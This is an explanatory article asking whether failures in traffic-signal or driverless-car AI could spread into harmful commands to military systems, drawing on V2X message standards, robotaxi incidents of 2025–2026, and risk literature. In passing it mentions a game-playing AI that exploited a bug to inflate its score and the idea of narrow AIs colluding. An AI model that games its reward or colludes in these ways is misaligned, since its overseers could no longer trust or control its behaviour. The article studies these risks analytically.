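# Could Traffic-Control and Self-Driving AI Send Harmful Instructions to Military Systems?

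## The question and its basic terms

Traffic-control AI is software that times a city's signals from live measurements of the traffic. Self-driving AI is software that drives a car without a human at the wheel. Both belong to civilian road transport, and in some places they already exchange messages. For example, a signal broadcasts how long its green light will last, and an approaching car adjusts its speed. People who write about AI risk have at times worried that civilian software could cause a catastrophe by directing a more dangerous system in another domain. A domain here means a field of activity with its own equipment, operators and rules, such as road traffic or air defence.

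Suppose a city uses an AI to control the traffic signals at its junctions, and a company runs a fleet of driverless cars through them. Then the signal software goes wrong. It may have a fault that makes it do something its designers never intended, or it may do exactly what they asked, such as keeping queues short, by a means they failed to foresee. The cars receive the bad messages first. Could the problem then spread until a military system, such as an air-defence battery, receives a harmful order that nobody in the armed forces meant to give?

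An attacker could start the same chain on purpose, but the scenario does not require one, and most recorded AI failures have not involved one. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) found some degree of malicious intent in eight of the 92 incidents then in a public database. The database includes only incidents that people noticed and reported, so the proportion is a rough guide.

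### Four meanings of "issue instructions"

The phrase "issue instructions" can cover four quite different events, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

A command is a message that the receiving system is designed to carry out. For example, a car unlocks its doors when it receives the signal from its key, without anyone reviewing the request. The military counterpart would be a message that a weapon's control system accepts as an order to fire. To do so, the system has to accept both the sender and the content of the message.

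A data feed is information that a system or person takes into account without being bound to act on it. For example, if a navigation app shows a jam on an empty road, drivers turn off into the side streets, though nobody ordered them to. Similarly, a false report of what is moving where might lead a military officer to make a bad decision, or the officer might not believe it.

Two systems can also fail together when they lose a shared dependency, a service they both need. A power cut turns off both the traffic lights and the pumps at the petrol station, but neither failure causes the other. A military base on the same supply also loses power until its generators start.

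The last term is a physical effect, which one vehicle can have on another without sending it a message. If a car breaks down across the gates of a fire station, the fire engine cannot get out. A broken-down car could block an army convoy in the same way.

Only a command is an instruction in the ordinary sense of the word. The distinction matters because checking who sent a message can stop a false command but does nothing about a blocked road or a failed substation.

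### Narrow AI, agents and cascades

Narrow AI is an AI system for one kind of task, with no general ability outside it. An article in Communications of the ACM gives two examples. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov but could not move a piece on a physical board. The car from Carnegie Mellon University and General Motors that won a 2007 contest for driverless vehicles could drive but not play chess. A signal-timing program is also narrow, with no representation of a missile and no output that means "fire".

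A narrow system can still have goals. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 survey of ways AI could end civilisation, Turchin and Denkenberger point out that a robotic car has a main goal (get from A to B), subgoals such as choosing a route, and a model of the road ahead. They suggest that somebody could turn machines with this limited agency into self-targeting weapons. That is a real worry, but it is different from the risk of a self-driving car sending harmful instructions to military systems.

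An article in HSToday, a homeland-security publication, takes the idea of subgoals further. An AI whose job is to keep the power on in several cities might learn to take power from somewhere else, and a driverless car might break traffic laws. One of the article's most severe examples is an AI that destabilises a nuclear power control system. In each worked example, however, the AI misuses equipment it already runs. No car in the article interferes with the power grid, for instance.

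A general-purpose agent is a different kind of system, which pursues varied goals by using software tools over many steps. Developers usually build it on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more text. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) describes autonomous AI more briefly as systems that can pursue goals and act in the world. The difference matters for this scenario because an agent with a web browser and the ability to run programs can at least try to contact anything online, whereas a signal controller sends a fixed set of messages to a fixed set of devices.

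A cascade is a chain in which one failure causes others, which cause more in turn. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two forms among AI systems. In an error cascade, one system's wrong output becomes another's input, and the mistake grows as further systems build on it. In a feedback loop, a disturbance returns to the system where it began. For example, a traffic signal might misjudge a queue, causing cars to reroute and create a new traffic pattern that makes the signal's estimates even less accurate. Cascades can also cross domains. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which AI controls the water supply that cools the data centres on which AI runs, so a failure at the waterworks would spread well beyond the water supply.

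### Coupling and complexity

How far a cascade spreads depends on how the parts of a system connect. The usual vocabulary for those connections comes from *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which the sociologist Charles Perrow sorted hazardous systems along two dimensions.

One dimension is coupling, which depends on how much slack a system has. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects another, leaving little chance to intervene. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US government summary for hospital staff, says that once such a process starts, it has to finish within a certain period. The other dimension is interactive complexity. Parts of a complex system can affect each other outside the planned sequence, whether or not anyone designed them to, so no single operator can immediately foresee what a given action will do.

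A nuclear power station is tightly coupled because heat keeps building whether or not the operators have understood the alarm. A university is loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture can move to another day. Both are complex, so Perrow needed a second dimension, coupling, to distinguish them. On Perrow's chart, dams are tightly coupled but simple in their interactions. Assembly lines are loosely coupled and simple, since everyone can see how a stoppage halfway along holds up the rest. Military early warning is tightly coupled and complex, like a nuclear plant. The chart includes rail, shipping and air travel, but not road traffic.

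Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in the long run in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. Proponents of a rival school, high reliability theory, point to organisations that have run dangerous equipment for long periods without a major accident, and credit training, redundancy and a culture of vigilance. Williams and Yampolskiy discuss an attempt to reconcile the two views using the idea of drift, in which local practice slowly departs from written procedure while nothing bad happens. When an emergency then requires everything to work closely together again, the operators are not ready. The same account includes a fair objection to Perrow, that an inevitable accident matters little in practice if the wait for it is longer than the system's life.

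Perrow's examples are mostly single systems, such as a plant or an aircraft, while the traffic scenario joins two. His terms still help separate two questions that are easy to confuse. Coupling affects how fast trouble would spread from the road network to the military one. Complexity affects whether there is a path between them that nobody planned, such as a shared cable duct, which may exist even if the networks are far apart on their designers' diagrams.

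### Where the worry appears

The scenario has no clear originator. Lists of AI dangers include harm involving transport systems and harm involving military systems, but usually without linking the two. Gizmodo's *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?*, an early popular example, mentions narrow AI misdirecting autonomous vehicles and taking control of a military installation in the same sentence, but as separate events. The article put such a catastrophe several decades away because infrastructure was not yet integrated enough. *Dark Speculation* (2025) likewise lists interference with transport and unauthorised control of advanced weapons as different classes of catastrophe, each with its own causal pathways.

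Turchin and Denkenberger come closest to the scenario. Their table sorts catastrophes by the power of the AI and by whose agency is involved. The human-error column includes both "Accident in critical infrastructure", for the narrow AI of 2018, and "Wrong command to robotic army", for the robots they expected soon after. They use "catastrophe" to mean human extinction or the end of civilisation, and they exclude accidents with self-driving cars from the discussion.

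In the paper, the argument about the robotic army is a single clause, that a large autonomous army could attack humans because of a command error. The paper does not explain who sends the wrong command or how the army comes to accept it. It describes human error as technical mistakes by programmers or operators, so the natural reading is that someone on the military side makes the mistake. Nothing in the paper suggests that the order comes from a civilian AI.

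The paper's table lists an accident as the cause of infrastructure failure, but the several paragraphs on the subject mostly describe a computer virus with some narrow AI that can adapt to many kinds of hardware and trick people into installing it. The paper mainly argues that power generation, transport and food production once worked without computers and increasingly cannot, so a large enough failure could cause famine. It also briefly mentions other possibilities, including hacked airliners, self-driving cars that hunt people, and fake news that starts wars. Together, the examples touch on all four meanings of "instruction": the army receives a command, the fake news is a data feed, the computers are a shared dependency and the airliner is a physical effect. The paper omits some items to avoid giving terrorists ideas, and it leaves the probability of each risk to future work.

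The most useful passage for the traffic question is their commentary on the list. They think a virus that hit only one of these domains would not cause an extinction-level catastrophe. That would take many viruses together, or one narrow AI able to affect almost all computers. Much of their case therefore depends on the spread from one domain to the next, which they explain by assuming malicious software that can adapt to nearly any platform. A signal-timing program with a bug in it cannot adapt in this way.

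Studies of military accidents tend to begin inside the military. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023)

In one scenario, a single defence system mistakenly detects an enemy attack, and waves of automated retaliation follow. The digital-rights group EFF (2018) worried that AI for command and control would run on insecure platforms, which would at least give outsiders a way to access it.

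In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) describe how narrow AI could lead to war without any machine giving orders to another. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's concept of a risk factor, something that may not be a catastrophe in itself but makes one more likely or weakens our ability to respond. Rivalry over AI between two nuclear states could turn military and raise the chance of a first strike. Changes in cybersecurity could also raise that chance if one state became better at protecting its own intelligence or obtaining its adversary's. Social-media algorithms could leave the public more polarised and worse informed, and governments less able to handle any crisis.

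These paths run through people and institutions, and most would take years. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call their thesis a hypothesis, and they propose causal links without estimating how strong they are. The paper makes a decent case that narrow AI can affect nuclear risk, but it doesn't support the idea that a traffic computer could order a launch.

### The competing view

A simpler view is that near-term risk stays within subsystems that communicate closely. On this view, a signal-control AI can cause crashes at its own junctions and perhaps mislead the cars that use its messages, but the harm goes no further. Williams and Yampolskiy come closest to stating this view directly when they write that the harm current AI does is "limited to power that we put directly in their control". The view is sensible because links between machines cost money, engineers build them for a purpose, and it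 is hard to think of a purpose for linking a traffic computer to a missile battery. Where two domains are connected, loose coupling gives people time to notice that something is wrong.

The same paper qualifies the claim almost immediately, noting that automated systems no longer malfunction only in isolation, because they now interact with people and with each other in real time. The view also conflates communication with coupling. Two systems that never exchange a message can fail in the same second if they draw power from the same substation. The view is therefore strongest for commands and much weaker for shared dependencies and physical effects. A civilian AI failure would refute the strong version if it led a military system to carry out an order without any close exchange of messages between the two.

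General-purpose agents raise another problem for the view that an AI system's harm is limited to what it controls. A city's signal program controls a set of lamps, but a company may give an agent a browser, passwords and permission to run code, so even harm within those limits could be considerable. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, one participant expected people to lose track of millions of autonomous agents whose combined behaviour nobody had intended. Another comment described risks of this kind as more a catalyst for other risks than a risk on their own. These are individual opinions, and neither explains how harm could spread from a road network to an army.

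## How traffic signals and driverless cars exchange messages

Some traffic signals and cars already exchange messages, so the road is the easiest place to check the view that an AI's harm stays among closely connected systems. Nearly all of these messages give the car information but don't control how it drives. The links that can direct many cars at once are inside the companies that operate the fleets. Even there, the large stoppages of the past year seem to have come mostly from answers that failed to arrive rather than from bad orders.

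### From the road detector to the car

When a car approaches a junction from a side street, a detector reports it to the signal controller, a small computer in a cabinet at the kerb. The detector is often a loop of wire under the asphalt, which involves no AI, or a camera on a pole, which may use image-recognition software, a form of narrow AI, to tell a car from a shadow. Both types only report the car to the controller, which may still keep it waiting.

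The controller sets the length of each green light. Many controllers follow a timetable for the hour of the day, or simple rules such as holding a green while cars keep arriving, up to a maximum. Some cities use AI software that predicts traffic and adjusts the timings at many junctions together. The controller's output to the lamps is a true command, since a lamp lights whenever current reaches it. However, US signal cabinets also contain a separate monitor that switches the junction to flashing lights if two conflicting directions get a green at once. A faulty timing program could therefore cause long queues much more easily than it could send two streams of traffic into each other.

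At a connected junction, a radio also broadcasts the state of the traffic lights. The message, called Signal Phase and Timing (SPaT), gives the current state of the lights for each lane and usually the time of the next change. CV PFS, a research programme that US road agencies fund jointly, describes the steps. Software in the controller, the radio or another computer in the cabinet converts the controller's data into a standard format. The radio, or roadside unit, then broadcasts the result ten times a second, so a car that misses one message gets another a tenth of a second later. Some places send the same data over the mobile phone network, and no part of the process requires AI.

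The car also needs to know which light applies to which lane. It gets this from a second message, MAP, which describes the layout of the junction. According to the US Department of Transportation, the timing data comes from the signal controller, and the layout generally comes from a traffic management centre. The same roadside unit broadcasts both.

A receiver in the car combines the two. For example, if the light will turn red in three seconds and the stop line is 80 metres away, the car's software can calculate that the driver is going too fast to stop and sound a warning. CV PFS uses red-light warnings to explain why the layout has to be precise. The first point of each lane should lie just before the stop line, because the software measures the distance from there. Utah DOT (2026), the state's transport department, describes the same arrangement in its report on a federally funded project,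 with the junction broadcasting and software in the vehicle warning the driver if necessary. The message does not control the brakes. A carmaker could make the car brake in response to it, but the command would then come from the carmaker's software.

A driverless car also has its own view of the road. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, fits its cars with cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The cars compare the readings with stored maps, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Most of the AI is in this part of the system, because the software has to recognise the colour of a lamp, predict what a cyclist will do and choose when to go. A radio message saying the light is green would be one input among several, but it would not be fully independent of what the cameras see, because the same controller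 runs the lamps and supplies the broadcast. A fault could make both wrong together, so the car's view of the crossing traffic is the better check.

### Message types and certificates

SAE J2735, a standard published by the engineering body SAE International, defines the format of these messages. Its main message types for junctions are below.

| Message | Sender | Content | Effect on the receiver |
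|---|---|---|---|
| Signal Phase and Timing (SPaT) | Roadside unit | State of the lights, time of next change | Informs |
| MAP | Roadside unit | Lanes, stop lines and permitted turns | Informs |
| Position correction | Roadside unit | Adjustments for satellite-navigation error | Informs |
| Basic Safety Message | Vehicle | Its position, speed and direction | Informs |
| Signal Request | Bus, lorry or emergency vehicle | Request for a favourable light | Controller may grant it |
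| Signal Status | Roadside unit | Whether the controller granted the request | Informs |

SPaT can also open or close a lane. USDOT's glossary describes "revocable" lanes, each with a rule that the broadcast can turn on or off, such as a kerb lane that takes traffic by day and parked cars at night. This is closer to an order than a countdown is, but it works like a road sign because the car's software still has to apply the rule.

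Anyone with a suitable radio could broadcast a false message, so genuine senders sign theirs. The US standard for this is IEEE 1609.2, which Iteris' *CTI 4501 CI Implementation Guide* lists as one of the options for signal messages. The sender attaches a digital signature, which is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute, and a certificate in which a trusted authority vouches for that key. If someone alters the message on the way, the signature no longer matches. Checking that a message comes from the sender it names is called authentication. To protect privacy, a private car's certificate shows that it is a legitimate vehicle without naming the owner. The certificate also lists what its holder may send, so the receiver can check that the sender is allowed to give a particular order, which is called authorisation. For example, a family car's certificate would not cover a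 fire engine's request for a green light.

A certificate does not show that a message's content is correct. If a controller has the wrong timings, or the layout predates the last roadworks, the roadside unit will sign the mistake and the cars will accept it as genuine. Certificates therefore offer limited protection when a signal AI fails without an attacker, because the faulty software would still have valid credentials. The narrow message format does help, because a J2735 message describes lanes, lights and vehicles, and a receiver outside road transport would have no way to act on it.

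### When a bus or fire engine requests a green light

Signal priority is the closest thing on the road to one party directing another's equipment. FDOT, Florida's transport department, lists emergency response, freight and public transport as uses for the request and status messages. A bus sends a request as it approaches the signal, the controller decides whether to grant it, and the roadside unit broadcasts the answer.

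How much the controller changes the signal cycle depends on the kind of request. Priority adjusts the normal cycle, for example by holding a green for a few extra seconds to let a late bus through. Pre-emption interrupts the cycle, usually for an emergency vehicle. Iteris' *SAE J2945/B Signal Intersection Applications* summarises an SAE guide that covers both and gives three ways to implement them. In Highways News' *US DoT issues V2X deployment roadmap*, Sarah Kaufman of New York University gives the example of a light that stays green or turns green for an approaching ambulance.

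A bus only makes a request, which the controller can reject. An ambulance's pre-emption is close to a command, because the controller normally carries it out and gives the ambulance a green light at that one junction. The controller still has to show the other street a yellow light first, and the ambulance driver still has to look. None of this requires AI. The ambulance can change the light only because a road authority installed equipment for that purpose, defined the request and decided who could make it.

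### How widely cities use connected signals

In its plan for connected roads, *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, USDOT aims to have equipment at 25 per cent of the signalised junctions in the 75 largest metropolitan areas and on 20 per cent of the National Highway System by 2028. It also aims for two carmakers to commit to the technology by then, which suggests that few cars on the road can receive the broadcasts. By 2031 it aims to cover 40 per cent of the country's junctions and half of the National Highway System, according to Highways News.

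These are targets, and there seems to be no public national count of connected signals for 2026 to compare them with. Individual projects can be large. A Texas scheme described in ITS America's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* has 15 uses, including emergency pre-emption and flood warnings, along more than 300 miles of highway. The technical rules are still changing. SAE issued a new draft of its *Connected Intersections Implementation Guide* (2026) in January. At a conference in June, federal officials announced a planned $20 million modernisation investment, according to the USDOT's intelligent transport office (ITS JPO, 2026).

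Signals timed by AI are even harder to count, partly because "AI" can mean anything from a camera that recognises lorries to software that times the signals across a whole district. There seems to be no national figure for them either. So at most US junctions, a signal fault probably still reaches a driverless car through the lights, as it does a human driver.

### Links inside a fleet

A robotaxi has much stronger links to its own company than to traffic signals. The company's dispatch system sends the car commands about which passenger to collect and where to go, and the car follows them. These commands are limited, since the car's software still controls the driving, including braking for pedestrians. Dispatch can also send commands to the whole fleet. During a power failure in December 2025, Waymo instructed its cars in San Francisco to pull over and park.

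Software and map updates have more authority, because they change the software that does the braking. They also give every car in a fleet the same faults, so if the software misreads a row of cones, the whole fleet is liable to make a mistake that would otherwise be limited to one driver. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) adds that Waymo stopped highway rides across the US while it updated the software for construction zones. Waymo had issued another recall after one of its cars met a flooded road in San Antonio.

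The third link is remote assistance, in which a person at a screen helps a car that cannot work out what to do. Depending on the company, this can mean sending the car information or commanding it. Waymo says its staff advise and do not drive. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the company told Senator Ed Markey in a letter that some US staff could prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it out of a traffic lane, but had done so only in training. Tesla gives its staff more control. Los Angeles Times' *Tesla robotaxis stall as Musk’s self-driving hype hits real-world traffic* (2026) reports that Tesla employees can operate the cars remotely, and that two of the 17 incidents the company had reported to the federal regulator were low-speed crashes under remote operation.

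The distinction is also less sharp than Waymo suggests. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes how a Waymo operator signals the safest action and the car typically proceeds. The car may follow the advice even if it is wrong. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) mentions a case from the US transport safety board in which a remote worker told a robotaxi to continue past a stopped school bus with its lights flashing.

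Markey's more serious fear is that hostile actors could seize an overseas assistance centre and get "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles", as Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026) quotes him. If Waymo describes its system accurately, its staff do not have that control; they answer questions from individual cars. The fear makes more sense for companies whose staff can drive the cars remotely. Waymo said in a February post (2026) that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any one time, for a fleet of 3,000. With so few agents, it is more exposed to the risk of too many cars needing help at once.

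### The San Francisco power failure

That day was Saturday 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The two best accounts are filings to the state regulator. Waymo (2026) wrote one, and the city's transport agency, SFMTA, wrote the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

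Signals began to go dark around noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and the company says they had no notable trouble for several hours. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Many of the cars stopped because, at some dark signals, a car's software asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced this precaution when its fleet was smaller. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual number, the agents fell behind, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. If all of them had asked for help at once, and 70 agents had been on duty as in February, each agent would have had about 12 cars waiting, not counting cars in other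 cities.

Waymo started to call some cars back at about 3 p.m. because its own buildings had lost power too. At about 5:55 p.m., it suspended its service and told the cars to park or return to their depots. The streets did not clear immediately, and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stopped Waymo blocked a bus or other public transport vehicle, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. Another Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40 per cent more emergency calls than usual, the great majority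 of them unrelated to driverless cars.

Waymo's explanation does not account for all of this. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic, nearly three hours before the surge in requests.

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car apparently needed outside help, and says the car drove on by itself in over 96 per cent of them. SFCTA, the city's transport planning authority, describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, but only 829 were there, so it has evidently counted stops as cars. Waymo points out that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic. But its percentage doesn't take into account how long the cars stood there, so a car that drove on after half an hour counts as a success. At a hearing in March, its representatives declined to tell the city's supervisors how long the stops lasted.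 Staff had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while city records show at least four. SFMTA admits that it can't properly tell from its records which harm the cars did and which the power cut would have done anyway.

Since then, Waymo has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. At the March hearing it reported more training for its hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. The fire and emergency departments wanted Waymo's software to receive their "avoid the area" notices automatically, but the company would not commit to that, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The blackout marker affects many cars at once, so if someone marked the wrong area, hundreds of cars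 might cross junctions with fewer checks.

Nobody sent a false order on 20 December, and neither the company's account nor the city's mentions a radio message from a signal to a car. The signals and Waymo's depots both lost electricity. The remote agents received more questions than they could answer, and a car blocked the ambulance and delayed it. The only fleet-wide command that day, to pull over, was meant to reduce the harm. In Perrow's terms, the cars were more tightly coupled to the remote agents than to the traffic lights.

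### Other fleet failures in 2026

San Francisco had a smaller version of the same problem on 4 July 2026, this time without a power outage. Crowds and closed roads after a fireworks show left Waymo cars stuck in traffic, some until their batteries ran out. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported dozens of cars, while SlashGear reported around a dozen. At one corner, a line of Waymos waited behind a disabled one instead of driving around it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Human drivers behind them gradually realized that the line was not going to move.

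One of those cars could stop the next without sending it a message. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, had noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in the December pictures. It suggested that a company might need to free particular cars first, which is hard if its software and staff treat each car as a separate case. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that after the July jam, the mayor asked the state to make companies prove they can cope with major events before they deploy. He has little power to set such rules himself.

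On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026). Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out, and local media reported waits of nearly two hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

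A later Chinese press account, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), reports more specifically that the cars lost contact with the company's cloud computers, which triggered a safety rule to stop where they were. It also mentions several rear-end collisions. The article does not name a source for the explanation, so it carries less weight than an official finding would. If the explanation is right, a missing message stopped about a hundred cars as effectively as a hostile order could have. The rule is much less sensible for a car in the middle lane of a ring road than for one car on a quiet street.

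Beijing responded by suspending robotaxi authorisations, as Gioino (2026) reported in May. They were available again by 23 July, according to San Vicente (2026) in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*. Meanwhile, officials had drafted a mandatory national standard, which was ready for approval in June. It would require a driverless car to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance using its own systems.

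## What one system needs to command another

Waymo can tell all its cars to pull over because its engineers connected them to the dispatch system, gave both ends the same message format and authorised dispatch to give orders. As far as public documents show, nobody has done the same for a city's traffic signals and a missile launcher. A harmful command from one to the other would therefore have to overcome the lack of a connection, a shared message format and authorisation.

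### Six conditions for a harmful command

1. The sender produces a message that would do harm if the receiver carried it out.
2. A route exists between the two systems.
3. The receiver can parse the message, which means breaking it into parts that its software can act on.
4. The message passes authentication and authorisation.
5. No automatic check or person stops it.
6. The receiver can do serious damage.

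All six have to hold for the same message, so it takes only one failure to break the chain.

A route can be a cable, a radio link or a series of computers that pass data along. Engineers usually know about the routes they planned, but a contractor who plugs the same laptop into two separate networks creates one that isn't on any diagram. A route achieves little by itself, because being able to contact a system doesn't mean being able to control it.

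Most receivers can parse only the few message types their designers chose, and military equipment is often so unusual that another system's messages are unlikely to match by accident. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on AI in physical machines, notes that fully autonomous military robots often run on custom-built AI. Large language models are an exception because they take any text as input, so the format hardly matters if one of them sits between two systems.

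Authentication and authorisation block commands from unauthorised senders if the receiver performs both checks. Some older industrial equipment performs neither and acts on any message in the right format.

Whether a person can stop the message depends partly on time. Williams and Yampolskiy list four factors: the delay between the AI's output and its effect, how much of the system's state operators can see, how closely they watch it, and whether they can correct a problem once they find it. An assembly-line operator has at least a few seconds between steps and can see a problem coming. In automated share trading, operators don't have that time and can't see the problem coming. Automation also tends to make operators less attentive and less practised, so a human check that seems adequate when it is designed may be weak by the time it is needed.

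To estimate the worst damage an AI could do, Williams and Yampolskiy suggest imagining that a hostile person has taken control of it and is trying to do as much harm as possible. This method can still produce an underestimate. They put the worst case for a robot vacuum cleaner at a few hundred dollars, then added a footnote about a similar machine that had caught the hair of someone asleep on the floor, which paramedics had to untangle.

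### Where a harmful message could come from

A sender could produce a harmful message because of a fault, a badly specified objective, an intruder or a plan. A fault (a bug or a broken part) might freeze a light on red or broadcast the wrong countdown, but it is extremely unlikely to produce a valid firing order by chance.

Software that works perfectly can still do harm if its objective is badly specified. Thomas (2018), a safety engineer, gives the example of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that crashed on landing at Warsaw in September 1993. The software used the weight on the landing gear and the speed of the wheels to judge whether the aircraft was on the ground. In a crosswind, one side touched down first, and the wheels slid on the wet runway instead of turning properly. So the software kept the wheel brakes off for four seconds and the reverse thrusters off for nine, by which time the aircraft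 was 1,525 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. The software had followed its specification, and Airbus later lowered the weight threshold from 6.3 tons to 2 tons.

An intruder who takes control of the sender can choose a message to suit the receiver. An AI could also send a harmful message as one of the steps it works out for itself to reach a goal. To plan that step, it would need some representation of the receiver and of what the receiver can do. A general-purpose agent may have one from the text used to train its language model, but a signal-timing program doesn't.

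### Why a traffic optimiser would not address a weapon

Most signals that respond to traffic still follow fixed rules, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), which says that several problems remain before learned controllers are ready for real streets. Researchers mostly build learned controllers with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions, usually in a simulated city, and training favours those that earn a high score, or reward.

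The inputs are traffic measurements, which in *CoordLight* (2026) describe conditions in each lane. *VissimRL* (2026) cites a survey of 160 studies to show that researchers mostly build both the inputs and the reward from common traffic measures, such as queue length and waiting time.

The outputs are even more limited. The controller in *CROSS* (2026) picks from a finite list of phases, each of which lets through traffic movements that cannot collide. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) describes a controller that follows a fixed order of phases and sets only how long each green light lasts.

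The reward in *CoordLight* is simple enough to write out:

R = −(Q_in + Q_out)

Here Q_in is the number of stopped vehicles on the lanes leading into the junction, and Q_out is the number on the lanes leading away from it. With eight vehicles stopped on the lanes leading in and three on the lanes leading away, the reward is −11. If five of them drive off, the reward rises to −6.

In this design, the program has no inputs that describe weapons and no outputs that reach them, and its reward depends only on queues. Destroying the road with a missile would presumably shorten the queue, but the program couldn't learn this from a traffic simulator that has no missiles.

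The reward can still lead to bad timings. A single car waiting on a side street lowers the score by only one point, while stopping a busy main road to let it out could lower the score by many more. A controller that only maximised this score might therefore keep the car waiting a long time, even if it was an ambulance. The reward in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* discourages long waits as well as long queues, which should help.

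One reasonable objection is that learned programs do not always stay within their intended outputs. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an AI from 2018 that was supposed to play a video game by moving a character around the screen. Instead, it found a series of seemingly random actions that exploited a bug and quickly raised its score. They suspect that similar weaknesses may exist in any program meant to limit what an AI can do. This justifies caution with software that can experiment on live equipment. It is less worrying for a controller that finishes training before installation and then only applies what it learned. Williams and Yampolskiy also regard the difference between a simulator and real streets as a barrier.

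*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reaches a similar view of narrow agents in general. People might be able to operate a system safely if developers limit both its abilities and its available actions, for example to driving a car. The paper makes an exception for collusion between narrow AIs, in which several systems together do what none could do alone.

### Four kinds of unsafe command

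So far the harmful message has been an order that someone should not have sent, but safety engineers use a broader definition. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that looks for danger in how parts of a system control each other, as well as in parts that break. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) defines an unsafe control action as one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment.

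The context is essential, since engineers would never include a command that was always dangerous. Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, gives the example of a computer that shifts a car into park while it is moving. The same command is harmless at the kerb. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which a command can be unsafe, which at a road junction might look like this:

- The controller fails to give a command that safety requires. A side street never gets a green light, and an ambulance is stuck there.
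- It gives a command that is dangerous in the circumstances. A green light sends cars onto a level crossing as a train approaches.
- It gives the right command too early, too late or in the wrong order. A light turns green before the crossing traffic has cleared.
- The command lasts too long or stops too soon. A yellow light is too short for cars to stop.

The six conditions fit the level-crossing case best because they describe how an unwanted command gets through. They are a poor guide to failures caused by a missing command, which require no format or password, only a receiver that depends on hearing from the sender. For example, robotaxis in San Francisco stopped while they waited for a reply. Stricter authentication can make this kind of failure more common, since it will sometimes reject a genuine message.

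A system can also trigger a response in another without controlling it. In the handbook's example, a high temperature reading may cause a controller to turn on a fan, but the thermometer does not control the fan. Similarly, air traffic controllers must respond when a pilot declares an emergency, though the pilot has no authority over them. By this standard, a traffic camera whose pictures alarm a military officer has supplied a data feed, not a command.

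Leveson and Thomas don't insist on a strict distinction between commands and feedback in practice. If an analyst mistakes a command for feedback, they should still find the same danger in the next stage of STPA, which examines what happens if that feedback is wrong or late. Calling a dangerous message "only information" is therefore a weak defence. The distinction still matters when choosing a safeguard, because a certificate cannot show that a message's content is correct. To cover security, the handbook adds a question about whether an adversary could have introduced the flaw.

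### The confused deputy

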